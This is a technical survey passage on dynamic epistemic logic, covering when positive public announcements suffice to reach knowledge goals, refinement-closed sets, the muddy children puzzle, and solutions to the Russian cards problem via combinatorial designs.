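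Even an honest report of ignorance can mislead, because real people are not logically omniscient. Anne may have received a hint that settles the matter but not worked out what it implies. She would then sincerely say that she does not know, although according to the logic she does. Her report also covers only the moment at which she makes it. Somebody may tell her the fact an hour later, and Bill would again be unable to tell whether she knows it.

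More complicated statements about what an agent does not know can become false when someone announces them. Saraf and Sourabh prove this for "a knows that b considers p possible". In the jury example, suppose Anne says, "Bill considers it possible that I won without getting a tip." This is true whenever she has won, but she can know it only if she knows that she has won, which requires the tip. On hearing her, Bill concludes that there was a tip, which makes her statement false.

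Formulas that stay true after being announced matter in practice because announcements are often meant to share true information without changing its truth, as Yamada (2026) points out in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*. A positive formula always has this property and can be recognised by its form. For other formulas, there is no such easy test when several agents are involved. Saraf and Sourabh cite a proof by Holliday and Icard that deciding whether a formula stays true after being announced is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the formula.

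### What a record establishes

A second objection is that knowledge may not be easy to verify either, because a record shows that somebody sent a message, but not that the recipient read, understood or believed it.

In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is going to be late for a job interview with Alice, whom he has never met. He leaves a message on the answering machine of Carol, a mutual friend, asking her to let Alice know. Carol does not get it in time. Bob considers it possible that Alice knows he is late, but she doesn't. A record of his call would prove that he made it, but not whether Alice knows.

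The objection is correct, so the step from a ledger entry to K_a p always rests on assumptions. Bob has to assume that Carol listened to her messages, that she reached Alice, and that Alice took in what she heard. But these assumptions are about particular people and channels, and one more message can replace them all. If Alice texts Bob that she knows he will be late, he has what he needs, even though texts, like the dinner e-mails, never produce common knowledge. If he had wanted to make sure that Alice did *not* know, no number of texts from third parties would have been enough, because somebody else could always have told her.

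How directly we can check knowledge also depends on how we define it. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) discusses a narrow notion, message knowledge, on which an agent knows a message if she can see it or could send it. We can check this from the agent's local state alone, meaning the information she holds. Knowledge in the sense of K is harder to check because it depends on which other states are in the model. For example, an agent who has received an encrypted message but lacks the key should not know what the message says. By the definition of K, however, she does know it unless the model contains another state in which she received different content under a different key. If the designer forgets to include such a state, the agent will wrongly count as knowing the content.

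"Alice knows that Betty knows the key" describes one agent's knowledge of another's knowledge. The formula is positive, so no hidden message can make it false. But verifying it requires finding out what Alice has seen of Betty, as well as looking in Betty's memory for the key. A positive formula is therefore stable, but not necessarily easy to check. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues write only that one can "often" regard positive announcements as protocols made up of straightforwardly verifiable information.

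Belief is a harder problem than delivery. In a variant of public announcement logic for messages that may be false, an announcement deletes no states but removes every link to a state where the message is false. Suppose Anne believes p and then hears ¬p. Since p was true in every state she considered possible, she loses every link and considers no state possible. "Anne believes p" is still true, but only because she now believes everything, including ¬p. Yamada's theorem covers this case, because positive formulas survive the removal of links, but that is little help to a designer. A real Anne would probably change her mind, and an observer who had watched her learn p would then be wrong about what she believes.

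### Changing facts and fading memories

The preservation results also assume that facts do not change, which Bozzelli and colleagues deliberately build into the "atoms" condition. Outside the model, facts do change. If Anne sees that a door is locked and leaves, and somebody then unlocks it, she no longer knows that it is locked, because it isn't, even though she has received no message.

Time stamps solve most of the problem of facts that change. "The door was locked at nine o'clock" remains true even if somebody opens the door at ten. This is one reason to prefer a dated ledger to an undated one, since each entry is about a fixed moment and knowledge of it can last. However, the goal must be about that moment too. If a protocol requires Anne to know whether the door is locked now, yesterday's entry doesn't help.

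Forgetting breaks the other condition, "Back". Suppose Anne got the tip, knew that she had won, and then forgot. She again considers it possible that she lost, and this possibility does not trace back to anything she considered possible just before, so the positive formula K_a p is no longer true. If the agents are programs, a designer can prevent this by making them keep what they receive. People can regain the knowledge by going back to the record, but that does not mean that they had it all along.

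An agent can become ignorant again by forgetting, but this doesn't make an ignorance condition easier to verify. If Eve has deleted a secret file, we still need to know that she made no copy, and this is as hard to check as whether she ever received the file.

Changing the facts works better. If Eve has learned a password, nobody can make her unlearn it, but its owner can choose a new one so that she knows only the old one. On the day of the change, the owner has good reason to believe that Eve doesn't know the new password if he chose it at random and has told nobody. After that, he must again assume that it hasn't leaked.

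## When do verifiable messages suffice?

If a designer searches only among positive announcements, no message will require the receivers to believe that somebody doesn't know something. But the search may miss protocols, because some goals might need such a message. Whether a goal needs one depends on the goal, on who may speak, and on whether some states agree on all the facts but differ in what the agents know.

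### Goals that require only knowledge

Messages about facts are enough when the goal is a positive formula, since such a goal does not require anyone to stay ignorant. If any announcement achieves the goal, so does announcing the true value of every fact the goal mentions.

This follows from two lemmas in van Ditmarsch and colleagues' *Positive Announcements*. The first is that true positive formulas remain true after every public announcement. The second is that if each fact a formula mentions has the same truth value in all states of a model, then so does the formula, however many K's it contains. This is because K_a χ then has the same truth value as χ. Agent a knows χ if it is true everywhere, and does not know it if it is false everywhere. We can therefore erase every K from the formula without changing its truth value.

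Let φ be the positive goal, φ° the same formula with every K erased, and δ the message that states the actual values of the facts in φ. In the actual state s, the following are equivalent:

1. ⟨!⟩φ is true: some announcement achieves the goal.
2. φ° is true.
3. ⟨δ⟩φ is true: announcing the values achieves the goal.

Statement 1 implies statement 2. If an announcement achieves φ and δ is announced after it, φ remains true because it is positive. All the facts in φ now have constant values, so φ° is also true. Announcements do not change facts, and φ° is only about facts, so φ° was already true in s. Statement 2 implies statement 3 because announcing δ right away makes the facts constant, so φ has the same value as φ°, which is true. Statement 3 implies statement 1 because δ is an announcement.

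So no search is needed. The goal K_a K_b q, "Anne knows that Bill knows q", is achievable exactly when q is true. The goal K_a p ∧ K_b ¬p is never achievable, because erasing the K's leaves a contradiction. But announcing φ° is not always enough. For the goal "Anne knows whether p", K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, erasing the K's leaves the tautology p ∨ ¬p, from which Anne learns nothing. The message has to be whichever of p and ¬p is true.

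The goals of the alternating bit protocol and TCP/IP are of this kind, so choosing the content of the messages would be trivial if public announcements were available. The difficulty in those protocols is that messages get lost.

Announcing all the values can reveal more than necessary. This is a problem only if somebody should not learn something, in which case the designer has left an ignorance condition out of the goal. Once she adds it, the first step of the argument fails, because φ may not remain true after δ is announced. After δ, everyone knows the value of every fact in the goal, and no further message can change whether the goal is true. Van Ditmarsch therefore describes δ as the most informative announcement for a given formula.

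### Speakers who can say only what they know

The message δ has no sender, whereas in group announcement logic (GAL) the members of a group can say only what they know. Perhaps none of them knows the value of every fact in the goal. If the goal is positive, it is still best for every member to announce everything they know. Galimullin, Alechina and van Ditmarsch use this in *Model Checking for Coalition Announcement Logic* to simplify the search on finite models without duplicate states.

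A speaker can announce only what she knows, which must be true in every state she considers possible. So whatever the members announce, every state that all of them consider possible remains. If they announce everything they know, only these states remain. The resulting model is therefore contained in the model that any other announcements would leave, and a positive goal that is true in the larger model is still true in the smaller one.

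The same reasoning applies when there are opponents. In coalition announcement logic (CAL), the agents outside the coalition make their announcements at the same time as the coalition, but these can only delete more states, which cannot make a positive goal false. Galimullin and colleagues also prove that it makes no difference whether the coalition must choose its announcement without knowing what the others will say or can adapt it to what they say.

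Agents also don't need luck to choose the right announcement. In the example about Pat and Quinn, Alice had to name the right candidate without knowing which one it was. "Say everything you know" is the same instruction in every state, and anyone can follow it without knowing whether it will work. If any joint announcement would achieve a positive goal, this one does.

A group can turn its pooled knowledge into common knowledge if that knowledge is positive. If a positive formula φ is true in every state that all members consider possible, it stays true in every state that remains after their messages, and everyone who was listening knows this. The method can fail for other formulas. For example, Anne and Bill's pooled information may imply that p is true and Bill does not know it, but this can never become common knowledge between them, because Bill would then know p.

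Goals with an ignorance condition may require a speaker to withhold some of what she knows. In an example from the same paper, two bidders each have 5, 10 or 15 pounds, and neither knows how much the other has. The first has 15 and the second has 5. The first wants the second to know that she has at least 10, but not whether she has 10 or 15. If she said everything she knows, he would learn that she has 15. She can achieve her goal by saying "I have 10 or 15 pounds", whatever the second bidder says about his own money.

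"Everything they know" may include what the speakers know about somebody's ignorance, and sometimes they have to include it even though the goal is positive. Suppose Alice knows that a company has a vacancy and that if Bob has heard about the vacancy, he is on the shortlist. Bob has heard about it but does not know whether he is on the shortlist. Alice does not know whether he has heard or whether he is on the shortlist. She tells him, "If you know about the vacancy, you are on the shortlist", and Bob now knows that he is.

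In symbols her message is ¬K_b v ∨ l, with v for the vacancy and l for the shortlist. It has a negation before a K, so it is not positive. To see whether a positive message could replace it, take a model with five states:

- "heard, listed", which is the actual state, and "heard, unlisted", which Bob cannot tell apart;
- "unheard, listed", "unheard, unlisted" and "no vacancy", which Bob cannot tell apart either.

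Alice considers "heard, listed" and the two "unheard" states possible. In either of the other two states, she would know which state it was. To let Bob know that he is on the shortlist, she has to delete "heard, unlisted". But this state is a refinement of "unheard, unlisted": the facts are the same, and Bob has only gained information. More exactly, the refinement relation links each state to itself and each "unheard" state to the matching "heard" state, and the "back" condition holds for every linked pair. Any positive formula that is true in "unheard, unlisted" is therefore also true in "heard, unlisted". Since Alice cannot rule out "unheard, unlisted", any positive formula she announces is true in both states. Several positive messages do not help either, because they can delete only "no vacancy", which is linked only to itself.

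An outsider who knew the shortlist could tell Bob that he is on it. The sufficiency result for positive goals thus holds for a sender who can announce any truth, but not always for named speakers. It holds for named speakers if, for each fact in the goal, at least one of them knows its value, because together they can then announce δ.

### When the facts identify the state

In many models no two states agree on all the facts. The two diaries and the bidders are examples; for the bidders, the two amounts of money determine the state. If such a model is finite, any goal that can be achieved with unrestricted messages can also be achieved with messages restricted to facts, even if the goal has ignorance conditions.

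To prove this, choose for each pair of states a fact on which they differ. This gives finitely many facts, and each state has a unique combination of values for them. Any set of states can therefore be described by a Boolean formula that joins its members' combinations with "or". Now let ψ be any announcement that achieves the goal. Announcing the Boolean description of the states that remain after ψ results in the same model, so it achieves the goal too.

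Replacing a message with its Boolean description also works when a named agent must make the announcement. If Anne knows ψ, then K_a ψ is true in every state she considers possible. Its Boolean description is true in those states too, so she knows the description and can announce it instead. Van Ditmarsch and French make the point about Boolean descriptions for card games, where the deal determines the state, and give it as a reason to study BAPAL, a logic that quantifies only over Boolean announcements.

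The muddy children puzzle shows how a message about facts can replace a message about ignorance. Each of three children, a, b and c, can see whether the other two have mud on their foreheads but cannot see her own forehead. There are eight states, one for each combination of muddy and clean children. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, which deletes the state where all three are clean. Then a says that she does not know whether she is muddy.

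Child a's remark deletes exactly one state, the one where only a is muddy. If b and c were both clean, a would see that, and after her father's remark she would know that she was muddy. In each of the other six states, she considers it possible that she is muddy and possible that she is clean. The plain fact "b or c is muddy" deletes the same state, and so does "a knows that b or c is muddy", since a can see them both.

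The translation depends on what the children have already heard. Here is "a does not know whether she is muddy" translated at three moments.

| When a says it | States that survive her remark | Fact with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father has spoken | all eight | none needed, since the remark tells nobody anything |
| After "at least one of you is muddy" | six of seven | b or c is muddy |
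| After all three have said together that they do not know | two of four | b and c are both muddy |

In the third case, the joint remark leaves only the states with at least two muddy children. If just one of b and c were muddy, a would now know that she was muddy too. She still does not know whether she is muddy, so both b and c must be.

This replacement makes the message easier to verify, because anybody can look at the foreheads of b and c, while nobody can look into a's mind. But the designer has to know the model before making it. Before the father speaks, for example, "b or c is muddy" would delete two states, while the original remark deletes none. The designer also has to be right that the children have no other source of information. If somebody may have whispered to a that she is muddy, a's original remark rules this out, but "b or c is muddy" does not.

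### Same facts, different knowledge

If someone may have been told something in secret, the model must include states that agree on all the facts and differ only in what somebody knows. The prize jury example needs such states because another juror may have secretly tipped Anne off that she has won (p). Bill cannot tell "won, no tip" from "won, tip", and Anne cannot tell "won, no tip" from "lost, no tip".

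Suppose the actual state is "won, no tip" and the goal is for Bill to know that Anne does not know she has won, K_b ¬K_a p. Announcing ¬K_a p achieves this by deleting "won, tip", the only state where Anne knows p. Bill is then certain of the actual state, and Anne still considers it possible that she has lost.

No sequence of positive announcements achieves this goal, however long it is. The state "won, tip" is a refinement of "won, no tip", so every positive formula that is true in the actual state is also true in "won, tip". A positive announcement can therefore delete at most "lost, no tip". If it does, Anne knows in both remaining states that she has won, and the goal can no longer be achieved. Otherwise nothing changes, and the same argument applies to the next announcement.

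Adding a fact t, "the juror gave Anne a tip", to the model seems to be an easy solution. t is true in "won, tip" and false in the other two states, so the facts now identify the state. The message ¬t is a negated fact, so it is both a Boolean and a positive announcement, and it deletes "won, tip" just as ¬K_a p did.

But to check ¬t, Bill would have to establish that no secret message reached Anne, which is the assumption he could not verify. Positive formulas cannot have a negation before "knows", but they can have one before any fact, whatever the fact is about, so calling the tip a fact makes the message formally positive but no easier to verify.

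A message can also be verifiable without being positive. In the muddy children puzzle, "a does not know whether she is muddy" is not a positive formula, but an observer who trusts the model can confirm it by looking at b and c. Whether a formula is positive depends on its form and the designer's choice of basic facts, while verifiability depends on what others can observe or record. Positive announcements are therefore a reasonable stand-in for verifiable messages only if others can check the facts and negated facts used to build them.

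Some negated facts pass this test easily. Anyone can check "The door is not locked" by looking at the door. "No message was sent" would pass if every channel to Anne kept a complete log, but it would be difficult to show that there are no other channels. A designer could therefore list, for each fact, whether others can check its truth, its falsity or both, and search only over messages that others can check. This would also limit the result for positive goals, because the message δ may contain a negated fact such as ¬t.

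### Which states a positive message can leave

In both the vacancy and the jury examples, one state was a refinement of another, so no positive message could delete the refinement and keep the other state. On finite models, this is the only limitation. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call a set of states closed under refinements if it contains every state of the model that is a refinement of one of its members. They prove that on a finite model, the sets that a positive announcement can leave are exactly the non-empty sets closed under refinements.

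One direction again follows from preservation. If a positive message is true in a state, it is true in all refinements of that state, so those refinements survive as well.

For the other direction, let T be closed under refinements. Take a state x in T and a state y outside it. Then y is not a refinement of x, or it would belong to T. On finite models, a state that satisfies every positive formula true in x is a refinement of x, so some positive formula φ_xy is true in x and false in y. For each x in T, let φ_x be the conjunction of the formulas φ_xy for all y outside T. Let φ be the disjunction of the formulas φ_x for all x in T. Then φ is positive. It is true in every x in T because φ_x is true there, and false in every y outside T because each φ_x includes φ_xy, which is false in y. Announcing φ therefore leaves exactly T.

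A designer can use the theorem to test whether restricting a protocol to positive messages loses anything in a particular model. Nothing is lost if no state is a refinement of a different one, because every set is then closed. This condition always holds for states that differ in their facts, but it can also hold for states with the same facts.

In a variant of the jury example, everybody knows that the juror has told exactly one person whether Anne has won, either Anne or another candidate, Carla. Anne and Carla each know which of them was told, and Bill knows the result but not whom the juror told. In fact Anne has won and the juror told Carla. There are two states in which Anne has won. In one, Anne knows this and Carla does not, and in the other, Carla knows it and Anne does not, so neither state is a refinement of the other. The positive message "Carla knows whether Anne has won" deletes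 the states in which the juror told Anne, and Bill then knows that Anne does not know whether she has won.

So a positive message can convey that somebody is ignorant. This works here because the model already includes the assumption that the juror told only one person. A record that his message went to Carla would support the announcement, but Bill would still have to trust that no second message went to Anne.

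### Two positive messages that no single one can replace

Any sequence of unrestricted announcements can be merged into one. The same is true of Boolean announcements, because the first message does not change whether the second is true, so announcing "α and β" has the same effect as announcing α and then β. Positive announcements cannot always be merged. If ⟨+⟩φ means "there is a positive announcement after which φ is true", then ⟨+⟩⟨+⟩φ can be true when ⟨+⟩φ is false. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example of this in APAL+, the logic with this quantifier.

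Their model has nine states. The fact p is true in all of them except w. Anne cannot tell apart the states within each of the groups {s, t, s′, t′}, {u, v, w} and {u′, v′}. The table gives the rest of the model.

| State | Is q true? | Bill cannot tell it from | Which message deletes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (actual) | no | s′ | neither |
| t | yes | u | neither |
| s′ | yes | s | the second |
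| t′ | yes | u′ | the second |
| u | no | t | the first |
| v | yes | – | the first |
| w | no | – | the first |
| u′ | no | t′ | neither |
| v′ | yes | – | neither |

The goal is that Anne considers q possible and knows that Bill knows whether q:

¬K_a ¬q ∧ K_a (K_b q ∨ K_b ¬q)

The first message is K_a p, "Anne knows p". It deletes u, v and w, because in each of them Anne cannot rule out w. Before the message, Bill could not tell t from u. Now that u is gone, he knows q in t.

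The second message is ¬q ∨ K_b q, meaning "if q is true, Bill knows it". It is positive because its only negation applies to a fact. It deletes s′ and t′, where q is true but Bill does not know it. Anne now considers only s and t possible. Bill knows ¬q in s and q in t, so the goal is true.

No single positive message can do this. Linking every state to itself, t to t′, u to u′, v to v′, s′ to t′, t′ to v′ and s to u′ gives a refinement relation, because linked states agree on the facts and "back" holds. Since u′ refines s, a positive message that is true in s must keep u′. For Anne to consider q possible afterwards, the message must also keep at least one of t, s′ and t′. It then keeps t′, which refines all three. But Bill cannot tell t′ from u′, and q is true in only one of them. Anne therefore considers a state possible in which Bill does not know whether q, so the second half of the goal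 is false.

The first message helps because it stops t′ from being a refinement of t. At the start, Bill is ignorant about q in both states. After the message he knows q in t but not in t′, so a positive message can then keep t and delete t′. The order matters because, if the second message came first, Bill would not yet know q in t, so that message would delete t as well, and Anne would no longer consider q possible.

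We can still merge the two messages in the usual way, but the result is not positive. The merged message has to say that Bill would know q after hearing that Anne knows p. He would know this exactly if he already knows that either Anne does not know p or q is true. The merged message is therefore:

K_a p ∧ (¬q ∨ K_b (¬K_a p ∨ q))

It contains ¬K_a p, a statement about Anne's ignorance. By sending two messages, the agents avoid having to make it.

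A designer who searches only for a single positive announcement can therefore wrongly conclude that verifiable messages do not suffice. She has to search for sequences of announcements. On a finite model their length is bounded, because every informative message deletes at least one state and the actual state always survives. With nine states, eight messages are always enough. If the goals are purely positive and the sender can announce any truth, the designer doesn't need to search for sequences, because a single announcement of the values is enough.

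### Verifiable messages and ignorance in the goal

Even if every message is verifiable, the goal may not be. The bidder with 15 pounds can make her announcement about as verifiable as possible by putting 10 pounds on the table, so that everybody sees she has at least 10. But her goal also requires the other bidder not to know whether she has 15. The money on the table does not show that, because he may have looked into her wallet before the auction.

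The nine-state model of the auction assumes that the second bidder has not looked. To drop this assumption, the designer has to add states in which he has. If nobody else can tell whether he looked, each new state is a refinement of the corresponding state in which he did not. Therefore no positive message about the two amounts, or about what anyone knows, lets an auditor who watches the auction conclude that the second bidder is still ignorant. The auditor can check every announcement and still not know whether the protocol has achieved its goal.

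## How can two card players exchange their hands in public without a third learning them?

In the Russian cards problem, Alice and Bob want to tell each other all the cards they hold while Cath hears every word. Cath must not learn who holds any card but her own. The deck has seven cards, numbered 0 to 6. Alice and Bob draw three each, and Cath gets the last one. All three know the deck and how many cards each player has, but they see only their own cards. Alice and Bob share no password or secret code.

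The problem appeared at the Moscow Mathematics Olympiad in 2000. Public-key encryption protects a message because an eavesdropper would need too long to decrypt it. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues (2005) explain in *Model Checking Russian Cards* that the card problem requires stronger protection, such that even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power cannot find the secret. Epistemic logic suits this requirement well because it already treats agents as perfect reasoners.

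### The goal and the ignorance condition

Alice can have 35 possible hands. Each leaves four cards, so Bob can have four possible hands, and the model has 35 × 4 = 140 states, one for each deal. Players cannot tell two deals apart if they hold the same cards in both. At the start, Alice and Bob each consider 4 deals possible, and Cath considers 20 possible.

Write q_a for "Alice holds card q" and q_b for "Bob holds card q". Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use three formulas, each a conjunction over all seven cards q:

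- Alice knows Bob's hand: K_a q_b ∨ K_a ¬q_b
- Bob knows Alice's hand: K_b q_a ∨ K_b ¬q_a
- Cath is ignorant: ¬K_c q_a ∧ ¬K_c q_b

The last formula prevents Cath from learning that Alice lacks a card that Cath doesn't hold either, without a separate clause. If Cath learned this about card 5, for example, she would know that Bob had it. Cath may still rule out whole hands, such as 013 for Alice, as long as she cannot tell who holds any card other than her own.

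### A list of five hands

Suppose Alice holds 0, 1 and 2, Bob holds 3, 4 and 5, and Cath holds 6, which we write as 012 | 345 | 6. Alice says, "My hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246." Each hand is compatible with four deals, so 20 deals remain.

Bob has at least one card from every hand on the list except 012, so he now knows Alice's hand. He would have learned it in any of the 20 deals, because no two hands on the list share more than one card. Any two therefore contain at least five different cards. Bob is missing only four cards, so he must have a card from at least one of the two hands and can rule that hand out.

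Cath can rule out only the hands that contain her own card.

| Cath's card | Hands that Alice may have |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

In every row, each card that Cath does not hold is in at least one of Alice's possible hands and missing from at least one other. If Alice does not have the card, Bob does. So whichever card Cath holds, she cannot tell who has any of the others.

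Bob then says, "Cath has card 6." Three deals remain, 012 | 345 | 6, 034 | 125 | 6 and 135 | 024 | 6. Alice and Bob can each tell which deal is the actual one by looking at their own hand. Cath already considered exactly these three deals possible before Bob spoke, so she learns nothing new from his statement.

The players need a minimum of two announcements, since *Lower Bound for the Communication Complexity of the Russian Cards Problem* (2008) proves that one cannot solve the problem. If Alice makes the only announcement, for example, she learns nothing about Bob's hand.

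### "I hold 012 or Bob does"

There seems to be a simpler solution. Alice could say, "I hold 012 or Bob does." Bob has none of these cards, so he would conclude that Alice holds them. Cath, who holds card 6, would seem unable to tell whether the deal is 012 | 345 | 6 or 345 | 012 | 6.

This would be correct if the message came from an outsider who had seen all the cards. The message "Alice or Bob holds 012" would then be true in eight deals, four where Alice holds 012 and four where Bob does. Cath would consider two of these deals possible, and each card she doesn't have would be with Alice in one and with Bob in the other.

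Alice can truthfully say that she or Bob holds 012 only if she knows it. If she didn't hold 012 herself, she would have to know that Bob did, but she can't know his whole hand before anyone has spoken. So K_a(012_a ∨ 012_b), where 012_a means that Alice holds all three cards and 012_b that Bob does, is true only in the four deals where Alice holds 012. Cath's own card tells her which of the four is actual, so she learns the entire deal. In *Keeping secrets with public communication*, van Ditmarsch (2002) finds the same flaw in "If you don't have 0, then I have 012", which Alice also knows only if she holds 012.

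### When silence would have been safer

Alice may instead say "I hold all of 0, 1 and 2, or none of them." This is true if her hand is 012, 345, 346, 356 or 456. Cath, holding 6, can rule out all but 012 and 345, so she cannot tell who holds any of the other cards. Alice knows this, because Cath would be equally unable to tell if she held 3, 4 or 5.

But Cath can also ask whether Alice would have said this with the hand 345. With that hand, Alice would have had to allow for Cath holding 0, in which case Cath would have learned that Alice had neither 1 nor 2, and so that Bob had both. A careful Alice with 345 would therefore have kept quiet. Since Alice did speak, she must hold 012, and Cath again knows the whole deal.

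After Alice's announcement, "Alice knows that Cath is ignorant" is true, but if Cath comes to know it, it becomes false. Like a Moore sentence, it does not survive its own announcement. Van Ditmarsch's remedy is to require common knowledge of Cath's ignorance. With C for "it is common knowledge among all three", a safe announcement of φ by Alice is the public announcement of

K_a φ ∧ [K_a φ] C(Cath is ignorant).

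If something is common knowledge in a state, it is true in every state reachable from there through any chain of the agents' links. Announcing that it is common knowledge removes none of these states, so it remains common knowledge. Cath therefore learns nothing more by assuming that Alice speaks only when it is safe. The list of five hands passes this test, since the table shows that Cath is ignorant in all 20 remaining deals.

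The condition must hold after every announcement, not just the last. Van Ditmarsch gives the example of Alice saying "I don't have 6" and Bob replying "Neither do I." Everyone then knows that Cath has 6, so Alice and Bob can work out each other's hands, and Cath has learned nothing. But this is luck, because if Cath had held 5, Alice's remark would have told her that Bob had 6. Alice could not rule this out when she spoke, so she did not know that her message was safe.

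### From seventeen billion lists to three

Alice can announce only what she knows, and all she knows about the deal is her own hand, so each announcement is equivalent to a list of hands she might hold. (Messages about facts are enough here because the deal settles every fact.) The list must include her actual hand and may include any of the other 34, which gives 2^34, or about 17 billion, possible announcements. Testing the ignorance condition on each would be slow, and Bob's possible replies add to the work.

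Most of the lists fail for simple reasons. If two hands on a list share two cards, Bob may be unable to decide between them, so no two hands may share more than one card. Only 22 of the 34 other hands can therefore appear on a list with 012. The rule also limits the list to seven hands, because seven cards form 21 pairs, each hand contains three of them, and no pair may occur twice.

The list also needs at least five hands. If card 4 occurred in only one hand on the list, and Cath held another card from that hand, she would know that Alice did not have 4. So every card must occur at least twice, which takes 14 places, and four hands have only 12. Since the list can have at most seven hands, Alice has to add four, five or six to her own from the 22 candidates, which leaves 108,262 lists to check.

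Of these, 102 work. Rajsbaum (2020), in *A Distributed Computing Perspective of Unconditionally Secure Information Transmission*, cites this number from van Ditmarsch's analysis. Counted by length, there are 60 lists of five hands, 36 of six and 6 of seven. One of the longest is

012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236, 245.

Every two cards occur together in exactly one of these hands. This arrangement is the projective plane with seven points, where the cards are the points and the hands are the lines. It is an example of a combinatorial design, a family of sets that covers all pairs (or triples, and so on) equally often. Every list of six is a list of seven with one hand left out, and every list of five is the one Alice used with the cards renamed. If lists that differ only by renaming the cards count as the same, there are only three solutions. A program that uses this symmetry needs to test only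 one list of each kind.

*Safe communication for card players by combinatorial designs for two-step protocols* (Albert, Aldred and colleagues, 2003) introduced combinatorial designs as a general method for such problems. *Additional Constructions to Solve the Generalized Russian Cards Problem using Combinatorial Designs* (Swanson and Stinson, 2014) extended the method to more deals. A protocol designer who recognises a problem as one about combinatorial designs can often look up a solution instead of searching for it.

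### When Cath knows the protocol

A protocol has to tell Alice what to say with any hand, including 013 or 456, so a list for the hand 012 is not enough. *A colouring protocol for the generalized Russian cards problem* (2012) defines a protocol as a rule that determines who speaks next and what they may say. A player's announcements may depend only on their own hand, the numbers of cards, the earlier announcements and the protocol itself. If Alice and Bob use the rule repeatedly, they have to assume that Cath knows it too.

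*Verifying Epistemic Protocols under Common Knowledge*, by Wang, Kuppusamy and van Eijck, uses a five-card deck to show how such knowledge can ruin a protocol. Alice and Bob have two cards each and Cath has one. Alice, who has 01, lists her hand and every pair from the other three cards: "I have 01, 23, 24 or 34." If Bob has 23, he can rule out every hand but 01. Cath, who then has 4, still considers 01 and 23 possible.

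Suppose Cath knows that the announcement was meant to tell Bob Alice's hand. If Alice had 23, Bob would have 01 and could not decide between 23, 24 and 34, so the announcement would have failed. Cath therefore concludes that Alice has 01. She can also conclude this from the rule, which can have produced this list only from 01, because 01 is the only hand in the list that shares no card with any of the others.

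One way to verify a protocol against an adversary who knows its goal is to announce that the protocol achieves the goal, then check that it still does. The adversary could also know the result of that check, which calls for another announcement and another check, and so on. Wang (2010), in *Epistemic modelling and protocol dynamics*, shows that in general one has to check every number of such repetitions. A single check is enough if the protocol achieves its goal from every possible deal, because "the protocol works" is then true in every state of the model and announcing it never deletes any.

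In the original solution to the problem, which passes this check, Alice adds up her cards and announces the remainder after division by 7. With 012 she announces 3. All seven cards add up to 21 and Bob's to 12, so he calculates 21 − 3 − 12 = 6 and knows that Cath has card 6. (If the result is not between 0 and 6, he adds or subtracts 7 until it is.) Each of the seven possible messages is consistent with five hands. Adding 1 to every card, with 6 becoming 0, turns the list of hands for one message into the list for another, and repeating this produces all seven lists, so only one needs to be checked for safety.

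A rule of this kind also produces Alice's list of five hands. If the players agree beforehand to give the cards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 the values 1, 0, 2, 6, 3, 4 and 5, the hands on her list are exactly those whose values add up to a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7.

Rajsbaum describes such rules as colourings of a graph. The 35 hands are the points, a line joins two hands that share two cards, and each message is a colour. Bob always learns Alice's hand if and only if no line joins two points of the same colour. This takes at least six colours, and there is a safe solution with six. Wang and colleagues also found one, using the Alloy Analyzer program.

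### Does the length of the protocol matter?

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues consider Alice adding a sixth hand, 245, to her list of five. It shares two cards with 246. In the actual deal, Bob still learns that she has 012. But for all Cath knows, Alice has 245 and Bob has 013, and then Bob could not tell whether Alice has 245 or 246. Cath is therefore unsure whether Alice and Bob know each other's hands, and her uncertainty is useful to them.

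The announcement is safe only if Cath thinks the conversation may continue. Suppose she knows that Bob must be certain of Alice's hand after one announcement. If Alice held 245 or 246, she could not have been sure that Bob would learn her hand, so Cath rules out both. That leaves 012, 034, 056 and 135. If Alice held 135, she would have had to worry that Cath held 0, because Cath would then have only 135 left. So Cath rules out 135 too, and since all the remaining hands contain 0, she knows that Alice has it.

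If longer conversations are allowed, the protocol must also cover deals in which Bob has not learned Alice's hand. *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem* gives a solution of this type for the original seven cards. It starts with a list in which some hands overlap too much. The thesis of the same title reports that the solution came from extending existing software for analysing such protocols.

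### Ignorance and good guesses

The ignorance condition rules out certainty, but it still allows Cath to think one player more likely than the other to hold a card. Before Alice speaks, Cath should give each card she doesn't hold an even chance of being in Alice's hand. After the list of five, Cath, with card 6, considers 012, 034 and 135 possible. If all three are equally likely, Alice has card 0 with probability 2/3, so Cath could bet on it and expect to win without knowing that Alice has it.

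The projective plane avoids this. Whichever card Cath holds, four of its seven hands remain possible for Alice, and each other card occurs in exactly two of them, so Alice and Bob are still equally likely to hold it. Alice could therefore always announce a list of seven hands.

Wang and colleagues prove that no deterministic protocol with two announcements is unbiased. They call a protocol deterministic if Alice's hand determines her message, and unbiased if all seven cards occur equally often in every list of hands she might announce. The number of hands in an unbiased list must be divisible by seven and cannot exceed seven, so each list has exactly seven. A protocol with both properties would therefore have to divide the 35 possible hands into five lists of seven with no hand in common, but no more than two such lists can exist together. Wang and colleagues' own protocol has six messages,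 with lists of seven, seven, six, five, five and five hands.

Alice can get around the theorem by choosing at random. Each hand lies in six of the projective planes, so she can pick one of the six with equal probability. Even if Cath knows how Alice chooses, she has no better than even odds. In *Avoiding bias in cards cryptography*, Atkinson, van Ditmarsch and Roehling (2007) propose an additional requirement on announcements to exclude this kind of bias. All the announcements they found that satisfy it are designs in which every pair of cards occurs equally often.

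### Other deals

If Cath has more cards, she can rule out more hands, and Bob finds it harder to identify Alice's. Suppose Alice has x cards and Cath has z, so Bob is missing x + z cards. Bob can always identify Alice's hand from her list only if no two hands on it share more than x − z − 1 cards. If z is at least x − 1, no two hands can share a card. But Cath stays ignorant only if each card occurs in at least two hands, so no list works. Albert and colleagues proved this limit.

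Who speaks first can matter. If Alice has four cards, Bob two and Cath one, Alice can start by taking a list of seven hands for the original problem and replacing each hand with the four cards it leaves out. Bob cannot start, because with x = 2 and z = 1 he is at the limit.

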